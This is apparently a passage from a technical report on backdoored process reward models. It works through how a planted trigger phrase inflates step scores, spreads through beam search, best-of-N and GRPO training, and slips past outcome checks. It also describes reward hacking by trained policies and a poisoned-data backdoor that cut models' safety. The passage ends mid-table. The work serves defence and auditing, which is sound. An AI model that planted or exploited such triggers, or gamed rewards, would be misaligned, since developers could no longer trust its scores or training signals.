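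Limiting each prefix to two surviving continuations delays the takeover by only one step, because the triggered prefix holds two places in the beam after one step and all four after the next. With a limit of one, each prefix in the beam keeps one continuation, so a trigger in one line of reasoning cannot displace the others.

A final vote does not reverse a takeover. Khalifa and colleagues return the most common answer among the surviving beams, but after a takeover all of those beams would descend from the same flawed step.

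### Averaging in tree search

In the tree search that Cinquin and colleagues tested, a trigger in the middle of a solution has no direct effect because the search doesn't use the PRM's score for that step. Suppose the search has finished eight solutions from the wrong step 3, and each would score 0.6 without a trigger. If one of them contains the phrase in its last line and scores 0.99 instead, the average rises from 0.6 to (7 × 0.6 + 0.99)/8, or about 0.65, which is still well below a sound branch that averages 0.9.

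If the effect of a trigger in step 3 carries over to later steps, all eight solutions end at 0.99, and so does their average. Averaging doesn't remove the error because every solution shares it. The search then visits the branch more often, which also raises the averages of the steps leading up to it. If a parent step has eight visits to a sound branch at 0.9 and eight to the triggered branch at 0.99, its average is 0.945, and 48 more visits to the triggered branch raise it to 0.979.

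Other versions of tree search have the PRM score each new step as they add it. A triggered step would start with an average of 0.99, which would fall as ordinary scores from below it were included. After seven solutions at 0.6, its average would also be 0.65. In either version, the averages determine only which branches the search explores. If the search returns the complete solution with the highest score, a trigger in the last line can still get a solution selected, as it can in best-of-N.

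### High scores by chance

An unpoisoned PRM also gives some bad steps high scores, and a search that maximises the score will tend to find them. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, derive a lower bound on how often this happens. They call a prefix viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. They assume that the PRM's score is the sum of the prefix's true value, a bounded bias, and noise that is independent across candidates and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

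Suppose the candidates at one step include V viable prefixes and U non-viable ones. Let Γ be the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any non-viable one before the noise is added. For any number λ, the probability that a greedy search picks a non-viable prefix is at least

Φ(λ/σ)^V × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^U],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The first factor is the chance that no viable prefix has a noise term above λ. The factor in brackets is the chance that at least one non-viable prefix has enough luck to overcome the gap and pass the same cutoff. Since the bound holds for every λ, one can use whichever value makes it largest.

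With 16 candidates and a gap of 2σ, the bound is 1.8% if four prefixes are viable but 20% if only one is, even though the PRM is equally accurate in both cases. A weak policy therefore makes the PRM's noise more dangerous, because fewer viable prefixes compete with more non-viable ones, any of which could score highest by luck. Drawing more candidates adds both viable and non-viable prefixes, so it does not reliably help.

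For a beam of width w, at least w non-viable prefixes must pass the cutoff together, so the factor in brackets becomes the probability of at least w successes in U independent trials. In the example with one viable prefix, a width of 4 lowers the bound from 20% to 5%.

The risks compound with depth, because a greedy search that has left the viable prefixes cannot return to them. If the chance of failure is at least δ at each step, the chance of surviving T steps is at most (1 − δ)^T. Over ten steps, the chance of failure is at least 16% if δ is 1.8%, and at least 89% if δ is 20%.

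Unlike this noise, a planted trigger causes a large error in the same direction every time. With carry-over, all continuations of a triggered prefix share that error, which violates the theorem's assumption that errors are independent. Under that assumption, a wider beam is safer because four lucky errors at once are much rarer than one. Joo and Klabjan also assume that noise and bias do not grow as the solution gets longer, but a trigger could have its full effect in the last line.

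The theorem does allow for bias, so a trigger's effect on the first step that contains it can fit the assumptions if the limit on bias is large enough. The bound then remains true but isn't very informative, because Γ depends on the widest gap between a viable and a non-viable prefix, and a trigger that raises the score of one bad prefix usually doesn't change that gap. In the example with four viable prefixes, the bound would stay at 1.8% even if one of the bad candidates had a planted score of 0.99 and was certain to win.

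### Keeping the beam varied

Joo and Klabjan's remedy is to stop the beam from filling with similar prefixes. Instead of taking the highest scores, their search chooses the set of prefixes that maximises

(sum of scores) − B × √(sum of similarities over all ordered pairs).

The similarity of two prefixes runs from 0 to 1 and is computed from the PRM's internal representation of them. B reflects how much the search should distrust the scores. Each prefix also counts as a pair with itself, so for a beam of four the penalty ranges from 2B, when the prefixes have nothing in common, to 4B, when they are identical. Joo and Klabjan prove that if similar prefixes have similar errors, and B limits the size of the error function, the penalty equals the largest total error that the chosen set could contain.

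Joo and Klabjan tested the rule with two small policies and a Skywork PRM on four sets of problems, with budgets of 16 and 64 trajectories. It was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 comparisons. It beat ordinary PRM-guided beam search by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points on MATH-500, and the difference on GSM8K ranged from −0.2 to 1.8 points. They report an average relative improvement of 17% to 35%, but averaging the relative gains calculated from their published accuracies gives 3% to 28%. Much of this improvement comes from AIME sets of 30 problems, where one extra right answer can be a large relative gain.

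The rule is useful against a planted trigger because it addresses errors that similar prefixes share. Suppose the four continuations of a triggered prefix each score 0.99 and have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, while the best sound prefix scores 0.9 and has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them. Replacing one triggered prefix with the sound one lowers the score by 0.09 and reduces the penalty by about 0.33B, so the rule makes the exchange if B is above 0.28. If the sound prefix scores only 0.6, as it might on a hard problem, B would have to exceed 1.2.

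Both values can be compared with those in a small experiment by Joo and Klabjan, who tried fixed values of B on 100 problems. Accuracy was 78% at 0.1, 77% at 0.3 and 74% at 1. A value that works in the easier case would therefore lower accuracy on ordinary problems only slightly, but one that works in the harder case could lower it more. Their standard method sets B separately for each group of candidates, according to how much the step scores vary within a solution. A backdoored PRM might also represent all triggered prefixes similarly, which would increase the penalty on them and make the rule more effective.

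The evidence on noisy scores has limited relevance to backdoors. When Joo and Klabjan added independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the PRM's scores, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and their rule lost 1.4%. That noise did not favour any phrase or carry over from a step to its continuations. Even when the rule keeps a sound prefix, it also leaves triggered ones in the beam, so a search that returns the highest-scoring solution can still return a triggered one.

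### Searches that get worse as they grow

When the verifier is imperfect, the advantage of verifier-guided search over plain sampling can shrink and then reverse as computation increases. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used two 7-billion-parameter policies to compare beam search with sampling the same number of complete solutions. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one returned solution is correct.

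On GSM8K problems, PRM-guided beam search led plain sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each method returned one solution. It was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On the hardest level of MATH problems, it led by 2.5 points at one solution but trailed by 37.8 points at 32. Beam search fell behind even though it examined eight candidates for every place in the beam, which gave it more text to choose from than plain sampling had.

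To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined searches guided by a related verifier that learns only from final answers. They had the policy complete each prefix several times to check whether it could still lead to a right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the policy had produced a viable prefix at every step, but at some step the verifier ranked all the viable ones too low to be kept. The PRMs in the main comparison were trained on *Math-Shepherd* data, which Yu and colleagues describe as noisy, so a better PRM might keep its lead for longer.

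A trigger would add to these failures, because the phrase appears more often in a larger search. It could also escape suspicion, because a developer who saw accuracy stall as the beam grew would already have an innocent explanation.

Yu and colleagues tried choosing prefixes at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, instead of always taking the top scores. This raised the chance that the search kept a viable prefix by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. How far it would weaken a trigger depends on a setting called the temperature. Suppose one of 16 candidates has a triggered score of 0.99 and the others score 0.7. A single draw picks the triggered candidate 55% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but only 8% of the time at a temperature of 1. The higher temperature protects the search by largely ignoring the PRM's scores, since a purely random choice would pick the triggered candidate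 6% of the time.

Their other remedy was to complete each prefix once and have the same verifier score the finished solution. That would expose a triggered step if its effect faded before the end, but not if it lasted until the last line.

### Why a small test can miss the problem

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that performance with a few samples generally does not predict performance with many. Their analysis uses the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers that pass a threshold against the share of wrong answers that pass it, for every possible threshold. As N grows, best-of-N picks from ever higher scores, so only the start of the curve matters, where the threshold is so strict that almost nothing passes. If the slope there is m and the policy is right with probability π, accuracy approaches

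mπ / (mπ + 1 − π).

Small searches depend mostly on the other end of the curve, and the two ends only weakly constrain each other. Dorner and colleagues confirmed this on GSM8K and MATH-500, where verifiers that performed similarly at small N diverged at large N.

A backdoor changes the part of the curve that small tests leave out. Suppose the policy is right 40% of the time, and the PRM is perfect except that it gives its highest score to any solution whose backdoor is active. Suppose also that the backdoor is active in 1 in 1,000 solutions, at the same rate among right and wrong ones. At the strictest thresholds, only triggered solutions pass, so the curve's slope is 1 and accuracy approaches 40%, the same as without the PRM.

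| Solutions sampled (N) | Chance that one is triggered | Accuracy of best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 87% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 99% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 62% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 40% |

A developer who tested this PRM with 16 samples per problem would find it excellent. If the phrase appeared only in wrong solutions, accuracy would eventually fall to zero as the number of samples per problem increased.

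*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a selector that is much less exposed. The verifier accepts or rejects each solution, and the system returns one of the accepted solutions at random. Compared with a verifier that accepts no wrong answers, the loss in success rate is at most N, the number of samples, times the average rate at which the actual verifier accepts wrong answers. If the trigger appears in 1 in 1,000 wrong solutions, the loss is at most 1.6 percentage points with 16 samples. Accuracy reaches a ceiling at large N, but in the example above it is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.001 × 0.6), or 99.85%.

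With the same PRM and trigger, accuracy is thus 40% when the system selects the highest-scoring solution and nearly 100% when it uses a threshold. Selecting the highest score lets a single triggered solution beat any number of correct ones, whereas a threshold gives it no more weight than each correct one. However, the threshold discards any useful information in the PRM's ranking of the solutions above it, and a real PRM would also accept ordinary errors. Scoring each solution several times would not remove the trigger's effect, because every repeat would contain the same error. The paper likewise treats repeated calls on one candidate as dependent.

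### Whether backtracking recovers

Best-first search can abandon a triggered step only if the scores of its continuations fall. Without carry-over, the continuations of the wrong step 3 score around 0.7, and the search moves to any waiting prefix that scores higher. With carry-over, they score 0.99, so the search stays on that branch.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes a search that backtracks at random, because small verifier errors accumulate when a search only moves forward. In one example, a verifier overrates one of three symbols by a small factor, 1 + ε, and the bias in the finished texts grows at least in proportion to ε times the square root of the length, until it reaches its maximum.

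Their algorithm, VGB, treats the partial solutions as a tree and takes a random walk on it. From any prefix, it can add a step or delete the latest one. The weight for adding a step is the policy's probability of writing that step multiplied by the score of the longer prefix. The weight for deleting is the score of the current prefix. The walk stays where it is half the time, which matters for the proof but doesn't affect the route.

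In the coat problem, suppose the walk is at step 2 and the policy gives the triggered version of step 3 a probability of 1%. If that version scores 0.99 and all others score 0.9, the walk moves to it in 1.1% of its forward moves. A greedy search with 16 candidates would choose it 15% of the time. The trigger has only a slight advantage over sound steps in the walk because the walk uses scores as weights instead of choosing the highest.

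Once the walk reaches the triggered step, carry-over gives going forward and going back equal weights of 0.99. With two steps remaining, the walk has a one in three chance of finishing the solution before it deletes the triggered step. With k steps remaining, the chance is 1/(k + 1), so the walk is likely to discard a trigger that appears early in a long solution. Without carry-over, the scores of 0.7 and 0.6 that follow make the walk more likely to go back, and the chance of finishing first drops to about one in four. Backtracking therefore usually recovers in this example, even with carry-over, whereas greedy selection cannot delete the step.

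The formal guarantee is stronger but requires stronger assumptions. If the algorithm can check the final answer exactly, and every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value, the walk eventually returns each solution with the correct probability. The number of moves in the proof grows with the square of the solution's length and the fourth power of 1 + ε. A trigger that raises a score from a true value of 0.3 to 0.99 creates an error of a factor of 3.3, which multiplies the number of moves by about 120. If the flawed step has no chance of leading to a right answer, no finite factor is large enough, and the guarantee does not apply.

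Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that does not require the exact check and assumes errors are limited on average rather than individually. It guarantees only that good solutions do not become too improbable.

The VGB experiments used short tasks, such as completing strings of brackets, writing test cases for a Python function and producing sentences without the letter "e". VGB generally matched the intended mix of outputs better than forward-only sampling, but usually used more compute. The version tested stops at the first complete solution, as in the calculation above, so it loses part of the guarantee. No one has reported running VGB with a backdoored PRM.

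## Deciding how much an outcome check protects

An outcome check tests only the final result, so a phrase in a reasoning step cannot change whether that result passes. A developer who has an answer key or a set of unit tests can use such a check to limit what a backdoored PRM teaches the policy. How well this works depends on how the training reward combines the check with the PRM's score. No known experiment has tested this with a backdoored PRM, so the evidence comes from arithmetic and from training runs with PRMs that had no backdoor and other imperfect graders.

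### Adding, gating and filtering

Let o be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let s be the solution score. Developers combine the two in three main ways:

- Added: the reward is o + a·s, where a is the weight of the PRM.
- Gated: the reward is o·s, so a wrong solution earns nothing.
- Filtering: the reward is o alone, and the PRM only chooses which solutions to train on.

The table applies them to the coat problem. It uses the mean step score, and the correct solution scores 0.9 on every step.

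| Solution | Score s | Added, a = 0.1 | Gated | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no trigger | 0.900 | 1.090 | 0.900 | 1 |
| Correct, trigger in one step | 0.918 | 1.092 | 0.918 | 1, and kept first |
| Wrong, no trigger | 0.660 | 0.066 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, trigger in step 3 | 0.798 | 0.080 | 0 | 0 |

In the added design, a wrong solution wins only if its score s exceeds the correct solution's by more than 1/a. That cannot happen if s stays between 0 and 1 and a is at most 1.

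Summing the step scores removes this protection, because s then has no upper limit. With a = 0.1, 15 triggers that each raise a step's score by 0.7 add 0.1 × 15 × 0.7 = 1.05 to the reward, slightly more than a correct answer adds. Writing new steps takes only 11, because each contributes its full score of 0.99. Gao and colleagues' reward of 5 for a correct answer is equivalent to a = 0.2, which reduces the number of new steps needed to six.

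A large weight has the same effect even when s is bounded. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models of 100 million parameters on synthetic word problems, rewarding both the answer and the steps. The best mixture weighted the answer reward at 0.2 and the step reward at 0.8. Adding step rewards raised accuracy by 4–5% on problems longer than any in the training data. A program compared every step with a known solution, so the step reward was exact. If a backdoored PRM supplied the step reward, these weights would correspond to a = 4, and a wrong solution scoring 0.99 would earn 0.79, more than any correct solution that scores below 0.74.

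The same paper tests a stricter rule that rewards a right answer only if every step is also right, and this rule improved results further. If a PRM replaced the exact checker, the rule would still never reward a wrong answer. The trigger would help only a solution that reaches the right answer through a step the PRM would otherwise have marked wrong.

Solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning are common. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Claude review 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the responses with correct answers. A PRM is supposed to give these solutions lower scores, which an outcome check cannot do. Suppose such a solution has four steps scoring 0.9 and a flawed step scoring 0.3, for a mean of 0.78. Under gating, it earns less than a sound solution with a mean of 0.9. If a trigger phrase in the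 flawed step raises that step's score to 0.99, the mean becomes 0.918 and the flawed solution earns more than the sound one. The policy then learns both the phrase and the flawed reasoning from a solution that passes the outcome check.

### Evidence for gating

Gating reduces ordinary reward hacking. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* compares three versions of a PRM reward for a model that must predict a program's correct output and write a test that exposes the bug. The model did both 23.34% of the time when every sample received the PRM reward, 24.03% when a sample had to achieve at least one of the two to receive it, and 27.69% when a sample had to achieve both.

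*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) reports the same ordering for mathematical proofs. Accuracy was 39.13% with no gate, 41.30% with a gate that still gave wrong proofs some reward, and 45.65% with a full gate. The share of wrong responses with high process scores fell from 34.2% to 18.7% and then to zero. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look, because 105 of the dataset's 151 problems went into training and the gap between no gate and a full gate is three problems out of the remaining 46. A language model also judged both the process and the correctness of the proofs, so the gate was not an independent check.

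Gated designs differ in how much weight they give the process score. *StructReward* (2026) gives 0.25 for a correct answer and up to 0.75 more for matching reference steps, plus a small consistency bonus. If a backdoored PRM supplied the process part instead, it would control most of the reward available to a correct solution. Tu and colleagues give 0.6 for a correct answer and up to 0.4 for the process. They also cap the process part, so a grade of 4 out of 5 receives the full 0.4. A cap is a useful precaution against a trigger. If a developer treated every solution score above 0.85 as 0.85, adding the trigger phrase to a sound solution that already scored 0.9 would not increase its reward.

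### Why a tiny bonus can have a large effect

In the table, the trigger adds only 0.002 to a correct solution's reward under the added design and 0.018 under gating. Those amounts look harmless, but many training algorithms do not use the reward directly. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most of these studies use, has the policy write several solutions to the same problem and computes the advantage of each as

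(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a group contains eight equally good, correct solutions, and one of them gets a bonus b for the trigger. The group mean rises by b/8, so the triggered solution is 7b/8 above the mean and the others are b/8 below. The standard deviation is √7·b/8, so b cancels out when the algorithm divides by it. The triggered solution gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38, whether b is 0.5 or 0.002.

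A solution that is the only correct one out of eight also gets an advantage of 2.65. Training therefore reinforces the phrase as strongly as it would reinforce a rare success on a hard problem. The effect grows with group size, because a single triggered solution in a group of G otherwise tied solutions gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 3.87 for a group of 16.

Exact ties are unusual with a real PRM. If the other solutions' scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, a bonus of 0.018 raises the triggered solution's advantage by only about 0.3. The bonus also matters little when the group contains both right and wrong answers, because the difference between them accounts for most of the spread in scores. Under gating, if four of eight solutions are correct, the triggered solution gets an advantage of 1.03 and the other correct ones get 0.99.

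The trigger therefore gains most on problems the policy always solves. This partly offsets the earlier point that a policy which reasons well has little to gain from the phrase, because the division magnifies the small score gain on easy problems. Groups in which every solution is correct also become more common as training goes on. A policy that is right half the time gets all eight solutions right in 0.4% of groups, but one that is right 90% of the time does so in 43% of them. The answer check gives no signal in those groups, so the PRM scores alone determine which solutions training reinforces.

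A developer could stop dividing by the standard deviation. The triggered solution's advantage would then be seven-eighths of its bonus, or about 0.016 under gating. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *GDPO* with a model learning to call software tools, where one reward covered correct calls and another covered format. Over five runs, the model used the correct format 76% of the time with the division and never without it. Neither reward involved a PRM, but the result suggests that removing the division can have side effects.

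### Normalising the answer and the process separately

Liu and colleagues instead recommend normalising each reward within the group before adding the rewards together, because ordinary GRPO often assigns the same advantage to different combinations of rewards. In their experiments, separate normalisation usually gave better results. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to be both accurate and brief scored 53.1% on AIME problems with it and 50.2% without it. However, separate normalisation could be dangerous when the PRM is backdoored.

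Take a group in which four of eight solutions are correct and the process scores are tied, except that one wrong solution contains the trigger. The outcome part is +1 for each correct solution and −1 for each wrong one. The process part is +2.65 for the triggered solution and −0.38 for the rest. With equal weights, the totals are:

| Solution | Outcome | Process | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with the trigger | −1 | +2.65 | +1.65 |
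| Correct, no trigger | +1 | −0.38 | +0.62 |
| Wrong, no trigger | −1 | −0.38 | −1.38 |

The wrong solution now scores higher than every correct one, although the outcome check worked perfectly. Liu and colleagues rescale the totals again across the whole batch, but this does not change their order.

Reducing the weight of the process part helps, but a small reduction may not be enough. In this example, the wrong solution scores higher than the correct ones at weights above 0.66 and still has a positive advantage at weights above 0.38. At a weight of 0.5, its total is +0.32, compared with +0.81 for a correct solution, so training would favour the correct solutions but still make the wrong one more likely.

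Gating the process score before normalising it fixes this. Wrong solutions then have a process score of zero, triggered or not, and total about −2, while correct ones total about +2. Liu and colleagues tested a similar condition by giving a length reward only for correct answers. Accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, partly because the model no longer kept wrong answers short to earn the reward. Lowering the weight of the unconditional length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses ran over the limit. A gate is therefore more dependable than a small weight. Gating does not help when all eight solutions are correct, because the gated score is then the same as the PRM's score, and the triggered solution again gets 2.65.

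### Problems where every attempt fails

If every solution in a group is wrong, a full gate gives all of them zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends gating against reward hacking but warns that on very hard tasks almost no solutions may pass the gate. It suggests an easier curriculum, initial fine-tuning or partial credit in that case.

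Giving partial credit for wrong answers makes the trigger effective again. If eight wrong solutions each earn a hundredth of their PRM score, the rewards are tiny, but dividing by their spread restores the differences between them to full size. A single triggered solution among seven tied ones again gets a normalized reward of 2.65. The added design has the same weakness at any value of a. Even if it ranks every correct solution above every wrong one, it can still reinforce the phrase on problems where all the sampled solutions are wrong.

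*VeriGate* trains on answers alone if a group contains both right and wrong solutions, and uses the PRM only if all the solutions are wrong. Before training, all sampled solutions failed on 46% of MATH problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 42% for a 7-billion-parameter one. On DAPO-MATH, a harder set, the shares were 83% and 79%. After one pass of ordinary GRPO, these shares had fallen by only two to six percentage points. A backdoored PRM alone would thus determine the reward for a large part of the training data.

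*VeriGate* uses summed returns and normalises them across every step in the group. Suppose all eight solutions are copies of the wrong coat solution, and one has the trigger phrase in step 3. That step's advantage is +0.41, whereas the same wrong step without the phrase gets −0.30. Training would make the step with the phrase more likely and the step without it less likely, and the answer check would not affect this.

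The paper proves that *VeriGate* is unaffected by any habit that raises all the returns for a problem by the same amount or factor, so it protects against a style that appears in every solution. It doesn't protect in the same way against a rare phrase, which sets one solution's return apart from the others. Once most solutions contain the phrase, much of that difference disappears, but nothing then discourages its use.

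The gate clearly helped when the PRMs were unpoisoned. On MATH-500, the smaller policy scored 39.8% with answer rewards alone and 14.2% when the product of the PRM's step scores replaced them. Using the product only in groups where every answer was wrong brought accuracy back up to 39.6%. The full method scored 41.6% with its gate and 34.0% without it. The paper also reports results for adding the answer reward to every step score on every problem, at weights from 0 to 1. Increasing the weight did not consistently improve accuracy.

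An outcome check does little to constrain the PRM when answers are almost always wrong, as a test on hard problems shows. The policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 under the training PRM but 0.03 under another PRM. *VeriGate*'s policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, a much smaller gap. But both policies solved fewer than 2% of the problems, so even *VeriGate*'s policy received nearly all of its process scores on wrong solutions.

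### Letting the PRM choose the training data

Ye and colleagues' method, PROF, uses filtering. The policy generates more solutions than training will use, and PROF sorts them into right and wrong using the answer key. It then keeps about equal numbers of each. Among the right solutions, it keeps those with the highest mean step scores. It selects the wrong ones either at random (PROF-POS) or for their low step scores (PROF-BOTH). GRPO computes the advantages from the answers alone.

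Under this design, a triggered wrong solution cannot earn a positive advantage. A triggered correct solution is more likely to pass the filter, but it then gets no more reward than any other correct solution. If all the solutions are right or all are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the group provides no training signal and the magnified bonus seen in the other designs cannot arise.

The phrase can still spread. Suppose the policy writes 16 solutions, eight of them right, and PROF keeps four right and four wrong. PROF always keeps a right solution that contains the trigger, whereas random selection would keep it half the time. PROF-POS keeps a wrong solution with the trigger half the time, so training sometimes penalizes the phrase. PROF-BOTH discards that solution because its step scores are too high, so the phrase isn't penalized. If the phrase is rare and equally common in right and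 wrong solutions, its net reinforcement is about twice as large under PROF-BOTH as under PROF-POS, and zero under random selection.

Ye and colleagues compared both variants with ordinary GRPO and with a blended reward, which added the mean step score to the answer reward at a weight of 0.8. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO | Blended | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
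|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The blended reward did worse than using no PRM, and the policy trained on it wrote increasingly long solutions full of repeated steps. This happened even though a weight of 0.8 on a bounded score could not rank a wrong solution above a correct one. The damage plausibly came from groups of solutions with identical outcomes, where only the PRM's score differed. If so, keeping wrong answers below right ones is not enough to prevent reward hacking, with or without a backdoor.

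PROF-POS seems better for a developer who does not fully trust the PRM. Its accuracy was about a point lower than PROF-BOTH's on the largest model but higher on the other two. With a much weaker PRM from Skywork, it still averaged 51.0% on the 7-billion-parameter model. In a separate check on the untrained model, filtering out the lower-scoring half of the correct responses removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning. Such responses would pass the filter if the flawed step contained a trigger.

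### Reducing the PRM's weight during training

Another option is to use the PRM early and then switch it off. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested this on agents that edit film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on 716 tasks, with a separate language model scoring each turn. The outcome reward came from a program, another language model or both, depending on the task. They normalised the process scores and outcome rewards separately. One run kept the process weight at 0.5 throughout, and another kept it at 0.5 for 20 updates and then lowered it to zero over the next ten.

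| Training reward | Overall score | Runs cut off before finishing | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.284 | 1.5% | 61 |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Outcome and process, fixed weight | 0.334 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Outcome and process, weight lowered to zero | 0.447 | 6.2% | 100 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept inspecting footage and calling tools until it ran out of budget. Lowering the weight prevented most of this and produced the best overall score. Most of the benefit came from the longest type of task, where the score was 0.293, compared with 0.201 for outcome rewards alone. The two methods scored nearly the same on the three shorter types.

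The schedule limits how long a planted phrase has to spread. If each update at full weight added 0.1 to the phrase's log-odds, a phrase that started in 0.1% of solutions would reach only about 1% before the PRM's weight hit zero, while one that started in 10% would reach about half. Outcome training would not remove the phrase afterwards unless it made answers worse. Zhao and colleagues chose when to lower the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. A phrase that spreads through correct solutions may give no such signal, so a developer would have to set the schedule in advance.

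### Checks that miss the problem

An outcome check protects against a backdoored PRM only to the extent that bad reasoning leads to bad outcomes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which bad reasoning can accompany a good outcome and a program can measure both exactly. A model is given an access-control decision, such as blocking a tool call, and must state the decision and explain which features of the case determined it. Because the rules are executable, the program can compute the true reasons and score every explanation against them.

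The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with several imperfect graders while recording the true score. One grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. With this grader, the model learned to pad its explanations, and by the end of training it cited an average of 7.5 of the ten features in one run and 8.6 in another. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three mattered. Its score from this grader reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised that score to an average of 0.871.

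A reward for the decision alone gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, because nearly every explanation already stated the right decision. A gate based on that decision would almost always have been open, so it would have done little to stop the padding. The same would apply to a PRM trigger on problems the policy usually answers correctly. The size of the harm is uncertain, since the loss of true score relative to exact training was 0.218 in the original runs but between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten repetitions with different software and models.

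At the same rate of ranking errors, graders that overrated explanations did more damage than graders that underrated them. Overrating, the kind of error a planted trigger causes, rewards a specific behaviour that the policy can learn, while underrating mostly wastes good examples.

An outcome gate can only be as reliable as the problems and reference answers it uses, so the training problems also need protection. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a policy trained with verifiable rewards, without changing the checker. They poisoned less than 2% of the training set so that harmful responses earned large positive rewards and refusals earned negative ones. The trained models did as well as before on ordinary tasks, but the trigger reduced their safety performance by 73% on average. This attack doesn't involve a PRM, but it shows that a checker can run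 exactly as written and still reinforce what an attacker wants.

### Spread through correct solutions

Even with sound problems and a full gate, the phrase can become common in correct solutions. This need not lower accuracy, which may keep rising, so the usual training metrics would look normal. Whether a solution is right isn't known while the policy is writing it, so a phrase learned from correct solutions will probably appear in wrong ones too, much as the "goblin" habit in OpenAI's models appeared outside the personality that had earned the reward.

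The phrase is a harmless habit of wording if users receive the policy's answers directly. It becomes harmful when someone later uses the same PRM to choose among the policy's solutions to problems that have no answer key. Guided search already exposes the PRM to the trigger by sampling many candidates, and training has made the phrase more likely to appear in each one.

This example uses the same policy, which is right 40% of the time, and the same PRM, whose only flaw is that it gives the phrase its highest score. The phrase is equally common in right and wrong solutions, and the search picks the best of 16.

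| Share of solutions with the phrase | Accuracy of best-of-16 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 50% | 40% |

The policy is no worse in the last row than in the first. Gated training has removed all of the benefit of the search without causing any wrong answers during training. These figures assume a trigger that dominates the solution score. In the coat problem, one trigger without carry-over doesn't raise the wrong solution's score above a correct one's. But a policy that has learned the phrase may write it in every step, and then the wrong solution scores 0.99 under all four combining rules.

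Majority voting does not use the PRM. The system samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer, so a phrase that leaves the answers unchanged has no effect on the vote. But voting fails whenever one wrong answer is more common than the right one, which is when a good PRM would be most useful.

A weighted vote, which adds up the PRM scores behind each answer, falls between the two. Suppose that out of 100 solutions, 40 reach the right answer and score 0.9 each, while 45 share the same wrong answer and score 0.6 each. The right answer wins by 36 to 27, although a plain vote would have chosen the wrong one. If half of each group contains the phrase and scores 0.99, the right answer wins by only 37.8 to 35.8. If the phrase is in more than about 65% of each group, the wrong answer wins. When every solution contains it, all the weights are equal, so the weighted vote gives the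 same result as a plain majority vote.

A weighted vote therefore loses the PRM's contribution but keeps the benefit of agreement among the solutions, whereas best-of-16 in the table does no better than picking a solution at random. During training, the most common answer could also replace a missing answer key. The trigger could not make a solution pass this check, but on problems where the policy usually makes the same mistake, the check would reward that mistake. Both uses of voting require answers that a program can compare, which suits numbers better than proofs or code.

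## Testing a process reward model for a planted trigger and repairing it

A developer whose tasks are proofs or open-ended code often has no answers to compare and must rely on the PRM's scores. The developer can first check the PRM for a planted trigger in four ways: insert suspect phrases into reasoning steps, search automatically for text that raises scores, train a small policy on the PRM alone, and compare the PRM with an independent one. The last three mainly produce suspected triggers, which the insertion test then confirms or rules out. No one is known to have run such an audit on a backdoored PRM, so the evidence for these methods comes from unpoisoned PRMs and backdoored language models.

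### Inserting phrases into steps of known correctness

The auditor starts with solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, such as those in ProcessBench, then adds a candidate phrase to that step and rescores each solution. In the coat problem, step 3 would become "As one readily checks, the tax is 10% of 80, which is 8." A clean PRM should still give this step about 0.3, while the backdoored PRM would give it 0.99.

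To interpret a change in score, the auditor needs to know how much harmless rewording changes it. Tiwari and colleagues measured this on two open 7-billion-parameter PRMs, using GPT-4o to edit solutions from ProcessBench. Some edits changed only the wording or order, while others were of a kind that should lower the score. The table shows the average change in solution score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

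| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
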